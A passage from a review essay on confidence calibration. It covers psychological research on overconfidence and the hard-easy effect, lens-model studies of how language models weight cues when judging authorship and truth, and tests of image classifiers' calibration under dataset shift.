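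Defenders of probabilistic mental models can reply that the theory predicts calibration only in domains where people have learned the right validities. Most people have lived among cities of different sizes, but few have had much chance to learn which features of an American state go with its voting rate. Overconfidence about voting rates might therefore come from wrong learned validities, which the theory allows. This reply is reasonable, but unless someone measures learned validities separately, any failure of calibration on a random sample can count as a sign that people did not know the domain. A summary of a later version of Griffin and Tversky's paper, *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (2002), mentions that weather forecasters, who soon find out how often they were right, make realistic forecasts of rain and snow. This fits the idea of learned frequencies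 well.

The two camps also disagreed about frequencies. Brenner and colleagues gave 39 Stanford students short personality profiles, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and asked them to predict how other students with that profile had answered 78 questions about themselves. Half the students stated their confidence in a prediction about one person. The other half estimated what percentage of people with the profile had given the answer. Both groups gave nearly the same figures, averaging 72.1 percent, while accuracy was 59.6 percent. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, also argue that judgments of frequency can be badly biased. This is a fair objection to the claim that asking for frequencies cures overconfidence. But these students estimated how often other people give an answer, not how many of their own answers were right, so the result does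 not conflict with the low estimates in Konstanz.

### Random error and the hard-easy effect

A third group of researchers, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu in 1994 and Soll in 1996, argued that some of the bias might not be psychological, because random error in people's judgments can look like overconfidence. Suppose a person is right on 75 percent of questions and has an underlying confidence of 0.75 on every one, but reports 0.65 half of the time and 0.85 the other half, at random. The person is right on 75 percent of the answers at each level, and so seems overconfident by 0.10 at 0.85 and underconfident by 0.10 at 0.65.

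Brenner and colleagues replied that this does not affect the simplest measure, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. In the example, both are 0.75. Random error can help explain why students who said "100 percent" were right less often than that, even on random pairs. But error that averages out cannot produce an overall gap of 14 points on selected questions. Random error can produce a gap at the ends of the scale, because errors there go only one way.

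Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, examined the problem across the whole literature. They described three artifacts that can each create a hard-easy effect even when people have no bias.

- **Scale ends.** A person who knows nothing about a topic is right half of the time and cannot report less than 50 percent, so any error in the reported number makes the person overconfident. For a person who knows every answer, any error goes down from 100 percent and produces underconfidence.
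- **Linear dependency.** Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the share correct, so the share correct enters both sides of the comparison. Take four quizzes that all have a true accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.75. By the luck of the questions, people get 0.80, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.70 right. They will seem underconfident by 0.05 on the two "easy" quizzes and overconfident by 0.05 on the two "hard" ones, a perfect correlation produced by luck alone.
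- **Regression.** Confidence and accuracy are only partly correlated, so the quizzes with the lowest accuracy will seldom be the ones with the lowest confidence. Some of this is measurement error. Some of it can be real, because certain topics are harder than they look, but a real difference between topics is still not evidence of a biased way of thinking.

Juslin and colleagues then collected 95 sets of results from selected questions and 35 from representative samples. Mean confidence was 73 percent in both groups. Accuracy was 64 percent on the selected questions and 72 percent on the representative ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point, respectively. Ignoring its sign, the bias averaged 10 points in the selected sets and 3 in the representative ones, so positive and negative errors canceling out explains little of the difference.

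They also made a comparison that the Konstanz control did not allow, by matching equally accurate selected and representative sets among those with accuracy below 70 percent. Both groups averaged 65 percent correct, but overconfidence was 10 points on selected questions and 5 on representative ones. Difficulty therefore cannot explain the whole difference, contrary to what Brenner and colleagues had concluded four years earlier. Random sampling does not remove overconfidence on hard topics, however, since the 5 points on representative questions had a margin of error of only 2. Juslin and colleagues' estimate of scale-end effects implies a bias of about 3 points at that accuracy, so perhaps half of the remaining overconfidence is an artifact.

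The hard-easy effect shrank as well. In 17 representative samples from the group's own laboratory, overconfidence rose by 0.63 points for every point accuracy fell. Correcting for scale ends reduced this to 0.41. To correct for linear dependency, the group used some of the questions in each sample to measure difficulty and the rest to measure overconfidence. With both corrections, the figure was 0.20, which did not differ reliably from zero, but the margin of error was 0.27, so a moderate effect could remain. Juslin and colleagues warn that mistakes in the two corrections could add up.

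They also argued that if people have a general bias toward overconfidence, it should appear on easy questions too. They found no study with representative questions in which people were right more than 75 percent of the time and still significantly overconfident. Griffin and Tversky's participants had correctly answered 68 percent of the questions on population, 51 percent on voting rates and 49 percent on education.

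The most telling figure in the review may be the 73 percent confidence found in both groups. Selecting questions lowers accuracy but doesn't change confidence, as one would expect if confidence comes from cues whose validity people learned elsewhere. Griffin and Tversky were still right that a random sample does not guarantee calibration on any given topic, and random error explains part of the shape of calibration curves. Juslin and colleagues acknowledge that none of this confirms the particular steps of the theory, such as the effortless recording of frequencies.

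### When confident answers are more often wrong

The dispute so far was about calibration. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, argues that resolution also depends on the questions, although earlier studies had repeatedly found that people are more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

His doubts go back to a 1975 experiment in which people matched pairs of opposites from languages they did not know, such as "tuun" and "luk", with English pairs such as "deep" and "shallow". They did better than chance, and they were more often right when they were more confident. The following year, he added pairs that he expected to mislead people. On those pairs, people were more confident when they were wrong.

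Koriat (2018) gathers 16 experiments that allow the same comparison. The tasks include answering general knowledge questions, comparing line lengths, remembering sentences and word lists, and predicting other people's preferences. In 11 experiments from his own laboratory, he divided the questions into those that most participants got right and those that most got wrong. The other five used questions that their designers had classed in advance as misleading or not. In all 16, people were more confident in their correct answers than their wrong ones on ordinary questions, and the reverse was true on misleading ones. This held even in two memory experiments where people got slightly more than half of the misleading items right.

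If most people get a question wrong, the wrong answer is by definition the popular one, so the result means that people are more confident when they give the popular answer. Koriat agrees, and takes popularity to be what confidence really follows. The result isn't circular, because the questions were divided using only people's answers, and that doesn't force those who give the popular answer to be more confident than the rest.

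Koriat gave 120 students questions drawn from five tasks. The questions ranged from ones that nearly everyone gets right to ones that nearly everyone gets wrong, and he analyzed 62 of each kind.

| Questions | Correct (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Resolution (area under the curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 68.6 | 70.0 | 0.600 |
| Most people wrong | 31.0 | 69.8 | 0.432 |
| All | 49.8 | 69.9 | 0.516 |

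The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and a value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to have higher confidence. The value was 0.674 on an earlier set of questions that Koriat had sampled representatively.

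The students' mean confidence was almost identical on the two kinds of question, although their accuracy differed by more than a factor of two. They could not tell which questions were misleading. On the questions that most people got right, they showed almost no overconfidence on average.

Koriat plotted students' confidence against the share who got each question right and found a U-shaped curve. Confidence was lowest on questions that about half of the students got right, and it was nearly as high on questions that almost everyone got wrong as on questions that almost everyone got right.

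Koriat explains this with a self-consistency model, in which people bring to mind a few cues, choose the answer that most of them support, and are more confident the more the cues agree. Because people with similar experience draw on much the same cues, each person's cues tend to support the answer that most people choose. Suppose that each person recalls three cues, and that 90 percent of the cues people could recall for a certain question point to the wrong answer. Then 97.2 percent of people answer wrongly, and for three quarters of them all three cues agree. Only 2.8 percent answer correctly, and they are less confident because nearly all of them have one cue that points to the other answer. If 90 percent of the cues pointed to the right answer instead, the same figures would hold with "right" and "wrong" exchanged. If the cues were evenly split, all three would agree for only a quarter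 of people. This produces both the U-shaped curve and the reversal.

The model differs from probabilistic mental models, where a single cue determines confidence. But in both, the same evidence produces the answer and the confidence, so people have no separate way to check whether the evidence is misleading. People who happen to know the fact are an exception. One of Koriat's participants was sure that Canberra, not Sydney, is the capital of Australia, because he had lived there. A few people like him could explain why resolution over all the questions was slightly above 0.5.

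If confidence follows agreement among people, it should predict which answer is popular better than it predicts which is right. For the full set of questions, the area under the curve rose from 0.516 to 0.591 when Koriat counted the popular answer as the correct one. Confidence rose with popularity for 114 of the 120 students. In ordinary life, the popular answer is usually also the right one, because people have learned from the world they live in. Koriat therefore attributes good resolution to that world as much as to the people in it. When researchers sample questions representatively, they will find that people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but this doesn't show that people have a general ability to do so.

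This pattern affects how people act. In an earlier experiment by Koriat, people bet on their answers. On ordinary questions they placed larger bets on their right answers and made money, but on misleading questions they placed larger bets on their wrong answers and lost money. Group discussion improved accuracy on ordinary questions and reduced it on misleading ones.

The mushroom classifier did not show this reversal even in the third wood, because its confidence rose when the stem agreed with the color, and the stem was still a valid cue. If the stem had also been misleading there, and right only 25 percent of the time, the classifier would have been right on 3.6 percent of its more confident answers and 25 percent of the others. Resolution reverses when the cues that raise confidence are misleading along with the cue that decides the answer.

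### Unusual questions and a changed world

A quiz can use misleading questions without changing the environment they are drawn from. The soccer cue keeps its validity of 0.91 among German cities however the questions are chosen, so a person has nothing to relearn, and a representative sample of pairs would restore calibration. If rich owners moved most of the top teams to small towns, the validity people had learned would be out of date, and even a representative sample of cities would not help. Gigerenzer and colleagues mention this second case only in passing, writing that a judge who is well adapted to one environment may do worse in a changed one "in a predictable way". Their experiments changed only the questions.

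A person's confidence depends on the cues that come to mind. Calibration and resolution therefore depend on how often each set of cues occurs and how often the resulting answer is right, regardless of what caused those frequencies. If the cue's validity falls to 0.50 among the pairs people face, answers based on it will be overconfident by the same 41 points whether a quiz writer favored exceptions or soccer teams moved.

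Selection works like a validity shift only when, among cases that look the same to the judge, it favors those where the cue is wrong. A quiz writer who never looks at the answers might instead include more pairs that people have to settle with a weak cue. Accuracy would fall, but confidence would fall with it, as it did when foragers brought the classifier more mushrooms with conflicting cues.

People can also learn from earlier quizzes how well they are likely to score. The Konstanz students had seen enough tricky questions to estimate their scores on the selected set to within about one answer in 50, even though their confidence in individual answers was far too high. Someone facing changed conditions for the first time has no such scores to go by.

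## Lens-model measurement of language models' judgments

The Konstanz experiments measured how confident and how accurate students were, but not which cues led to which answers. Psychologists usually infer this by collecting many judgments from one person and calculating how the judgments vary with the cues. Language models suit this method well because researchers can give one model thousands of cases, record the probability of every answer, and examine the model's internal states.

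### Two regressions and one equation

The analyst fits two linear regressions to the same cases, using the same cues. One predicts the criterion, such as an applicant's later grades, and the other predicts the judge's estimate of it. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, credit Tucker (1964) with the equation that combines their results:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

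- **r_a**, achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- **R_e** is the correlation between the criterion and the first regression's predictions. It measures how predictable the world is from these cues.
- **R_s** is the correlation between the judgments and the second regression's predictions. It measures how consistently the judge applies a linear rule.
- **G**, matching, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the world does.
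- **C** is the correlation between the two regressions' errors, meaning any agreement that a linear use of the listed cues does not explain.

The equation holds because the criterion and the judgment are each a prediction from the cues plus an error, and the errors of a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues. The correlation between judgment and criterion therefore splits into a part from the predictions and a part from the errors.

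In an earlier version of *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth collected results for 259 sets of judging conditions from 78 papers. The published version (2008) has 249. In the earlier version, achievement averaged .55, with R_e at .79, G at .81, R_s at .80 and C at .05. Replacing each judge with a regression model of their own judgments would have raised R_s to 1 and average achievement to .64, so people lost some accuracy by applying their own rules inconsistently.

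### A shift in one of two cues

In a simple example, a judge uses two uncorrelated cues whose validities, stated as correlations, are .7 and .5. The judge has learned these validities exactly and consistently weights the cues in that proportion, so R_s is 1 and the second term of the equation is zero. Because the cues are uncorrelated, R_e is the square root of the summed squared validities, √(.49 + .25) = .86. The first cue then changes, but the judge keeps using the same weights.

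| Validity of first cue | R_e | G | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| .7 (training) | .86 | 1.00 | .86 |
| 0 | .50 | .58 | .29 |
| −.7 | .86 | −.32 | −.28 |

When the first cue becomes useless, achievement falls by .57, from .86 to .29. The world is less predictable, so even a perfect judge could reach only .50. The rest of the loss comes from the weight the judge still gives to the useless cue. When the cue reverses, the world is as predictable as before, so the entire loss comes from the judge's outdated weights, and relearning them would bring achievement back to .86.

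Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases from others. In the original world, a judge with perfect weights but a consistency of only .34 would also have an achievement of .29. That judge needs to apply its weights more consistently, whereas the judge with the useless cue needs new weights and, to raise its achievement above .50, new cues.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used this approach to compare language models with two institutions. They estimated how much weight the European Court of Human Rights gave each of 45 yes-or-no cues in 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial, and did the same for ten models judging the same cases. They measured the cosine similarity between each model's weights and the court's, which equals G if the cues are standardized and uncorrelated. The similarity ranged from −.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to .84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and models whose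 weights were closer to the court's were also more accurate.

In a second comparison, with a lender's past credit decisions, five models were right on 44 to 54 percent of a balanced set of applicants, but DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 percent of them and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 percent. The cues predicted the models' decisions better than they predicted the lender's, so the models were not erratic. But their cue weights had almost nothing in common with the lender's, with similarities between −.25 and .06. The lender gave some weight to sex and foreign-worker status, so a closer match would not always be an improvement.

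Weller and Barkett also described the institution's weights to the models in words. With this description, no model's similarity got above .21 on the credit cases, but on the court cases GPT-5.4-nano's rose by .91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by .68. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people, too, learn best from information about how the cues relate to the criterion.

### What models represent and what they answer

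A regression on a person's judgments cannot show whether the person missed a cue or noticed it and misused it. Laubrock separated these possibilities in six open-weight language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each had a base version, trained to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further as an assistant.

The main task was to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages (cut to their first 25 words), 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock also used two public datasets. One has negated statements to judge as true or false, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The other has 1,600 hotel reviews, half by guests and half by people who had never stayed at the hotel.

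Laubrock measured what a model represents by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's internal states, and testing it on new texts. He measured what the model answers by taking the difference between the log probabilities of the two possible answers. He scored both with d′, which is zero if the scores do not separate AI texts from human texts and negative if human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores. A d′ of 1 means that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text 76 percent of the time.

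| Dataset | d′, probes | d′, answers | G, probes | G, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1.35 (median) | −0.81 to 0.28 | .69 to .78 | −.61 to .37 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 (median) | −1.01 to 0.60 | – | – |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 (median) | −0.49 to 1.64 | – | – |
| Negated statements | 4.31 to 4.54 | −0.88 to 4.54 | – | – |
| Hotel reviews | 2.49 to 3.01 | 0.00 to 0.86 | .97 to .99 | .15 to .83 |

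On all three kinds of German text, the models represented who had written it, but their answers mostly did not reflect this. The probes' high G values are expected, because Laubrock trained the probes on the right answers. The text's word counts also carried the information, since a classifier that used only those counts reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats.

For the chats, Laubrock ran the two regressions on 34 text properties. After post-training, G for the answers was −.49 in Gemma 3 4B, −.58 in Gemma 3 12B, −.61 in Qwen3 and −.57 in Apertus. These four models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability as signs of AI. But long words and adjectives were more common in the students' messages, while the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Only OLMo 2 had a positive G, at +.37.

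Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype. Earlier AI assistants typically wrote formal, elaborate prose, and writing about AI often describes AI prose that way, but current models can imitate a group chat. If the models did learn this stereotype, this is a validity shift like the one in the last row of the two-cue example. Laubrock could not test the explanation directly. Qwen3 weighted the cues in much the same way before post-training, with a G of −.53.

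On the hotel reviews, post-training lowered G from .83 to .26 in Gemma 3 4B and raised it from .17 to .53 in Qwen3. After post-training, all the models that Laubrock analyzed treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail had almost no validity. They ignored first-person pronouns, which were more common in fake reviews and were the most valid single cue. Despite its G of .83, the base Gemma 3 4B judged poorly, with a d′ of only 0.45, probably because the base models relied mostly on whether a review was positive or negative. That cue was useless because half the reviews of each kind were fake.

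Post-training reduced d′ for authorship by 0.34 on average, though only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three wordings of the prompt. On negated statements, the first stage of post-training raised d′ from 0.80 to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54 for Apertus. Probes of both models were at ceiling throughout. A probe that Laubrock trained on plain statements ordered the negated ones backward because it had learned whether the city and country belong together, a cue that "not" reverses. The base models may have relied on the same cue.

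To test whether post-training had changed the representation or how the model used it, Laubrock copied internal states between the two versions of a model while they processed the same prompt. For authorship, he tested two model families. Halfway through the network, copying the states at the words of the text had no effect, but copying the states at the question and answer cue that followed the text transferred the difference in judgment. Earlier in the network, the states at the text also contributed in one family, Apertus. For negation, post-training had also changed the representation of the statement, strongly in one of four models.

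### Training on news and judging chats

To test whether training data can set the cue weights, Laubrock fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and varied what he added. In one condition, he added about 2,000 judgments that correctly labeled news articles as "human" or "AI". In another, the labels were random. He trained each condition three times and averaged the results.

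| d′ of answers on | No judgments added | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on newspaper and textbook texts, though other AI models had written those texts. The same training made their answers on the chats worse than chance. The models still represented who had written each chat, about as well as before training (probe d′ = 1.32).

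The model had apparently learned to use the cues that identify AI news, and in chats those cues indicate the opposite. To check this message by message, Laubrock trained a probe on news in the original base model and applied it to the chats, which it also ranked backward. Its scores correlated .68 with the answers of the correctly trained models but only .04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Word counts from the news also ranked the chats backward, so the reversal comes from the texts, not the network.

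Laubrock's study is the closest evidence so far to the constructed classifier, because Laubrock controlled the added training labels, the cues were valid where the model learned them, and the model's answers followed the same cues where they were misleading. Laubrock also searched the training data of two models and found thousands of true-or-false questions but no requests to judge authorship. This fits the idea that ordinary post-training harms authorship judgments in the same way, but the study does not prove it.

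### From answers to confidence

Almost all of these results concern the models' answers rather than their confidence. A negative d′ means that human texts got higher "AI" scores than AI texts did, which doesn't show that the model was overconfident. It also doesn't necessarily mean that the model gave many wrong answers of a given kind, because in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts.

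In Laubrock's pilot study, four commercial models judged the chats and rated their confidence. None called more than 16 percent of the AI messages "AI", but Claude Opus 4.6's ratings ranked AI messages above human ones 69 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 20 to 34 percent, well below chance.

Laubrock also told the open-weight models that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts were by AI. By Bayes' theorem, going from 20 to 80 percent should raise the log odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text, the same correction that a classifier needs under label shift. The base models' log odds rose by 6 to 51 percent of that amount, and those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. In one of these five, stating the human share before the AI share cut the change by nearly half.

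The lens model can also analyze confidence directly, with correctness as the criterion (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and confidence as the judgment. G then measures whether confidence depends on the cues in the same way as correctness. The analysis has to specify whether confidence means the probability of an answer or a stated rating, because the two are different signals. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that each helped predict when four models would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other.

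Achievement in this analysis is the correlation between confidence and correctness, so it measures resolution and can miss a failure of calibration. For the mushroom classifier, achievement rises from .33 in the training wood to .50 in the second wood, even though the classifier is badly overconfident there. To detect the overconfidence, one can subtract correctness from confidence for each answer and regress the difference on the cues.

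Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, ran a similar pair of regressions on seven models that reason in writing before they answer. Both regressions used sequences of one to five words in the reasoning as cues, across 21,500 multiple-choice questions. One predicted the probability of the chosen answer, and the other predicted whether that answer was right. The two sets of influential phrases overlapped only partly. In a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, "looking", "yes" and "option" were associated with higher confidence, and "consider", "perhaps" and "stuck" with lower confidence. None of the twenty single words with the largest weights for confidence had any weight for accuracy.

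Ozaki and colleagues conclude that such phrases cause overconfidence, because calibration improved when they told models to avoid the five phrases that raised confidence most. But the expected calibration error (ECE) also fell in five of the seven models when they were told to use those phrases. Under that instruction, Phi-4 mini's accuracy dropped from 66 to 24.5 percent, and its ECE was 0.132. Mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most 38 percent, which is strangely low if the phrases raise confidence. Both instructions may have disturbed the models in other ways. The better evidence is that making the phrases less likely during generation, without any instruction, reduced the ECE in several models.

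### Do answer probabilities combine evidence correctly?

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, examined the difference between two answers' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. As evidence gets stronger, an ideal judge with noisy evidence should become more confident in its correct answers and less confident in its wrong ones. It errs on an easy case only when noise pushes the evidence just past the line between the two answers, so it should have little confidence in the wrong answer.

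The logit difference showed this pattern in nearly every test of contrast, size and shape. It showed the same pattern when Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B judged which of two cities has more inhabitants, although Qwen was right on only 61.8 percent of the pairs. On harder questions about blurred scenes of objects, larger differences were still associated with correct answers, but confidence in wrong answers did not fall as the image got clearer. Kumaran and colleagues consider this case unresolved because nobody knows how an ideal judge would answer these questions. They say a model could depart from the ideal by using irrelevant information, ignoring relevant information, or combining the evidence wrongly.

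Here too, a model's confidence can rank its answers well and still be too high or too low overall. In one contrast test, the model was told to withhold any answer with less than a 60 percent chance of being right. It withheld 87.7 percent of its answers, and 91.2 percent of the withheld answers were correct.

The tests also do not show whether the logit difference reflects how reliable the evidence is. If it does not, the same difference will go with lower accuracy when reliability drops. The experiments did not vary reliability separately from strength, which would be necessary to settle this. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) reports that when a text and a picture conflict, models' preferences shift with the reliability of either one. But a cue can lose its validity without looking any different, as cap color does.

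Models can also misjudge how much of an earlier belief to keep. When new evidence is independent of what a judge already knows, Bayes' theorem adds the full log odds from that evidence to the full original log odds. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models given a proposed answer to an arithmetic problem kept only 20 to 65 percent of their original log odds between the other candidate answers. They kept more when the proposal came from a user than from a software tool.

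### What the regressions can miss

Linear regression cannot detect cues that matter only in combination. Suppose half the statements in a set are negated, and half of the negated statements and half of the others name the city's actual country. Neither the match between city and country nor the word "not" correlates with truth, so R_e is zero, although together they determine whether each statement is true. A model that judged every statement correctly would have an achievement of 1, and C would account for all of it.

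C also reflects cues that the analyst left out. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged .03 when experimenters supplied the cues and .13 when judges had to find them, probably because judges used information that nobody had listed.

Reducing judgments to two categories also loses information. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticizes earlier reviews for not correcting for this loss or for measurement error. The mushroom classifier's answers always follow cap color, so a regression on its answers would give the stem no weight. A regression on its log odds would recover the weights of both cap color and the stem.

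Correlated cues make the weights hard to interpret. In the training wood, color and stem correlate .8 and .5 with toxicity, and .4 with each other because both vary with toxicity. A regression predicting toxicity from both cues gives color a weight of .71 and stem a weight of .21. In the second wood, where color is useless, the stem's weight rises to .50, although stem still correlates .5 with toxicity. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by varying a source's track record, the quality of its current evidence and the independence of the reports separately, so that every combination occurred.

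A regression on existing texts shows which properties the judgments vary with, but it can't show which ones cause them, even when the cues are uncorrelated. Laubrock's 34 text properties were often correlated, and the answers may have depended on something else that varied with them. Zhang and colleagues and Laubrock's fine-tuning study provide stronger evidence because they changed a cue or the training labels. Probes have a similar weakness to regressions, because the model may not use the information a probe finds when it produces an answer. A probe also learns cue validities from its own training data, so it can fail on new data, as hallucination detectors often do.

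## Image classifiers tested on changed images

Researchers can measure an image classifier's calibration directly, which the lens-model studies of language models mostly did not do. Tests on changed images need a baseline, because a network can be overconfident even on new images of the kind it was trained on.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that newer image networks made fewer mistakes than older ones but were worse calibrated. They found that network size and training techniques strongly affected calibration, but could not explain why.

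Błasiok and colleagues' explanation, that those networks fitted their training pictures perfectly, also makes sense in terms of cues. Such a network's cues are always right on the training pictures, so log loss pushes its confidence toward 1, but the same cues are right less often on new pictures. The network has learned the cues' validities in a small sample, which differ from their validities in the environment the sample came from.

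### Blurred and noisy pictures

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how calibration changes as images become more distorted. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to the test images at five strengths each, leaving the correct labels unchanged.

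They compared an ordinary network with several methods meant to give better probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by one number, chosen on undamaged pictures. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages the results of many runs. An ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks that start from different random weights. The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE across the damaged versions of each dataset. A quarter of the damaged versions had an ECE above the upper quartile. The last two columns come from a test with online advertisements, discussed below.

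| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

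Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage to the pictures increased, with every method Ovadia and colleagues tested. Good calibration on undamaged pictures usually did not carry over to damaged ones. Ensembles were the most robust method on pictures, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so size probably doesn't explain the ensembles' advantage. A more likely reason is that separately trained networks make similar predictions on familiar pictures but different ones on damaged pictures, where averaging the predictions therefore lowers confidence.

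The networks could also be very confident about pictures that fit none of their categories. Most of the networks trained on handwritten digits gave high-confidence answers to pictures of letters.

### Newer models and realistic changes

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), by contrast, found that newer image models were underconfident. It compared three older models (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three it calls current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated because of their underconfidence. ConvNeXt classified 86.2 percent of the pictures correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer classified 81.8 percent correctly, with an ECE of 0.038.

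Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on 95 damaged versions of ImageNet, with 19 kinds of damage at five strengths each. As the damage increased, ECE rose in the older models and fell in the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer ones.

A model's ECE can fall even when its confidence drops less than its accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 86 percent of ordinary pictures with a mean confidence of 77 percent, and on 70 percent of damaged pictures with a mean confidence of 68 percent. Its accuracy has fallen by 16 points and its confidence by only nine, but the gap between them has shrunk from nine points to two. Hekler and colleagues attribute their result to shift raising confidence relative to accuracy in every model, which offset some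 of the newer models' initial underconfidence. Correcting that underconfidence beforehand, for example with temperature scaling, could therefore worsen calibration on severely damaged pictures.

On ImageNet-V2, confidence rose relative to accuracy by similar amounts in the newer and older models, if each model stayed consistently underconfident or overconfident there. Under more severe changes, it rose less in the newer models.

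ImageNet-A, one of these severe tests, contains 7,500 natural photographs selected because a ResNet-50 network got them wrong. Calibration got much worse in the older models, one of which was a ResNet-50, and stayed about the same in the newer ones. The ResNet-50's result reflects the selection of photographs as much as the network, just as people's overconfidence on trick quiz questions reflected how the questions were chosen. The selection cannot explain the other two older models' poor calibration as directly, because it was not based on their errors.

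The newer models' advantage did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, the Vision Transformer and ResNet on a set of 10,015 pictures of skin lesions and applied 15 kinds of damage to the test pictures. ECE rose with the error rate in all four models. They suggest that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive earlier training on similar photographs, not from the networks' design, but they did not test this separately.

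Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, give some evidence that earlier training plays a role. They trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on changes that could happen in practice, such as tissue slides with a different stain, mammograms from another scanner and wildlife photographs from new places. Classifiers built on large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, with every recalibration method tested. A comparison of model sizes indicated that the pretraining explained the difference.

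Of the training methods compared, combining label smoothing with entropy regularization gave the best calibrated probabilities under shift, before any recalibration. Both techniques discourage high confidence. Label smoothing replaces a training label of 100 percent with a slightly lower figure, and entropy regularization penalizes confident answers. Among models trained from scratch, the combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and halved it on two sets of natural photographs, Living17 and Entity30. Among classifiers built on pretrained models, it gave the lowest ECE under shift on six of the eight tasks but often worsened calibration on familiar pictures. This would be expected if training simply lowered confidence everywhere, because lower confidence improves calibration where accuracy has dropped and worsens it where accuracy has not, even if the model cannot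 tell the two situations apart.

Among methods applied after training, the choice of formula mattered little. Single models were better calibrated under shift when the recalibration data also included some pictures of textures unrelated to the task, but this often worsened their calibration on familiar pictures. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than their individual members, both on familiar pictures and under shift.

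### A judge that underestimates success

A model can also err in the other direction after a shift. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a vision-language model on data from 52,598 recorded attempts to estimate the probability that a robot completed its task from ten frames of video.

| Test videos | Number | Successful (%) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same robot model, separate recordings | 268 | 41 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
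| Laboratories and robots not in the robot training data | 459 | 57 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Clear videos from community users | 135 | 44 | 0.027 | 0.052 |

On the unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the model often gave a lower probability of success than the share of attempts that succeeded. This makes it underconfident when it judges an attempt successful. If it gives a probability of 0.70 where 90 percent succeed, its confidence is too low by 0.20. But a probability that is too low makes the model overconfident when it judges an attempt a failure. If it gives 0.20 where 40 percent succeed, its confidence in failure is 0.80, but only 60 percent of those answers are right. Chen's result shows that a shift can cause both underconfidence and overconfidence in the same model, but not that the model was underconfident overall.

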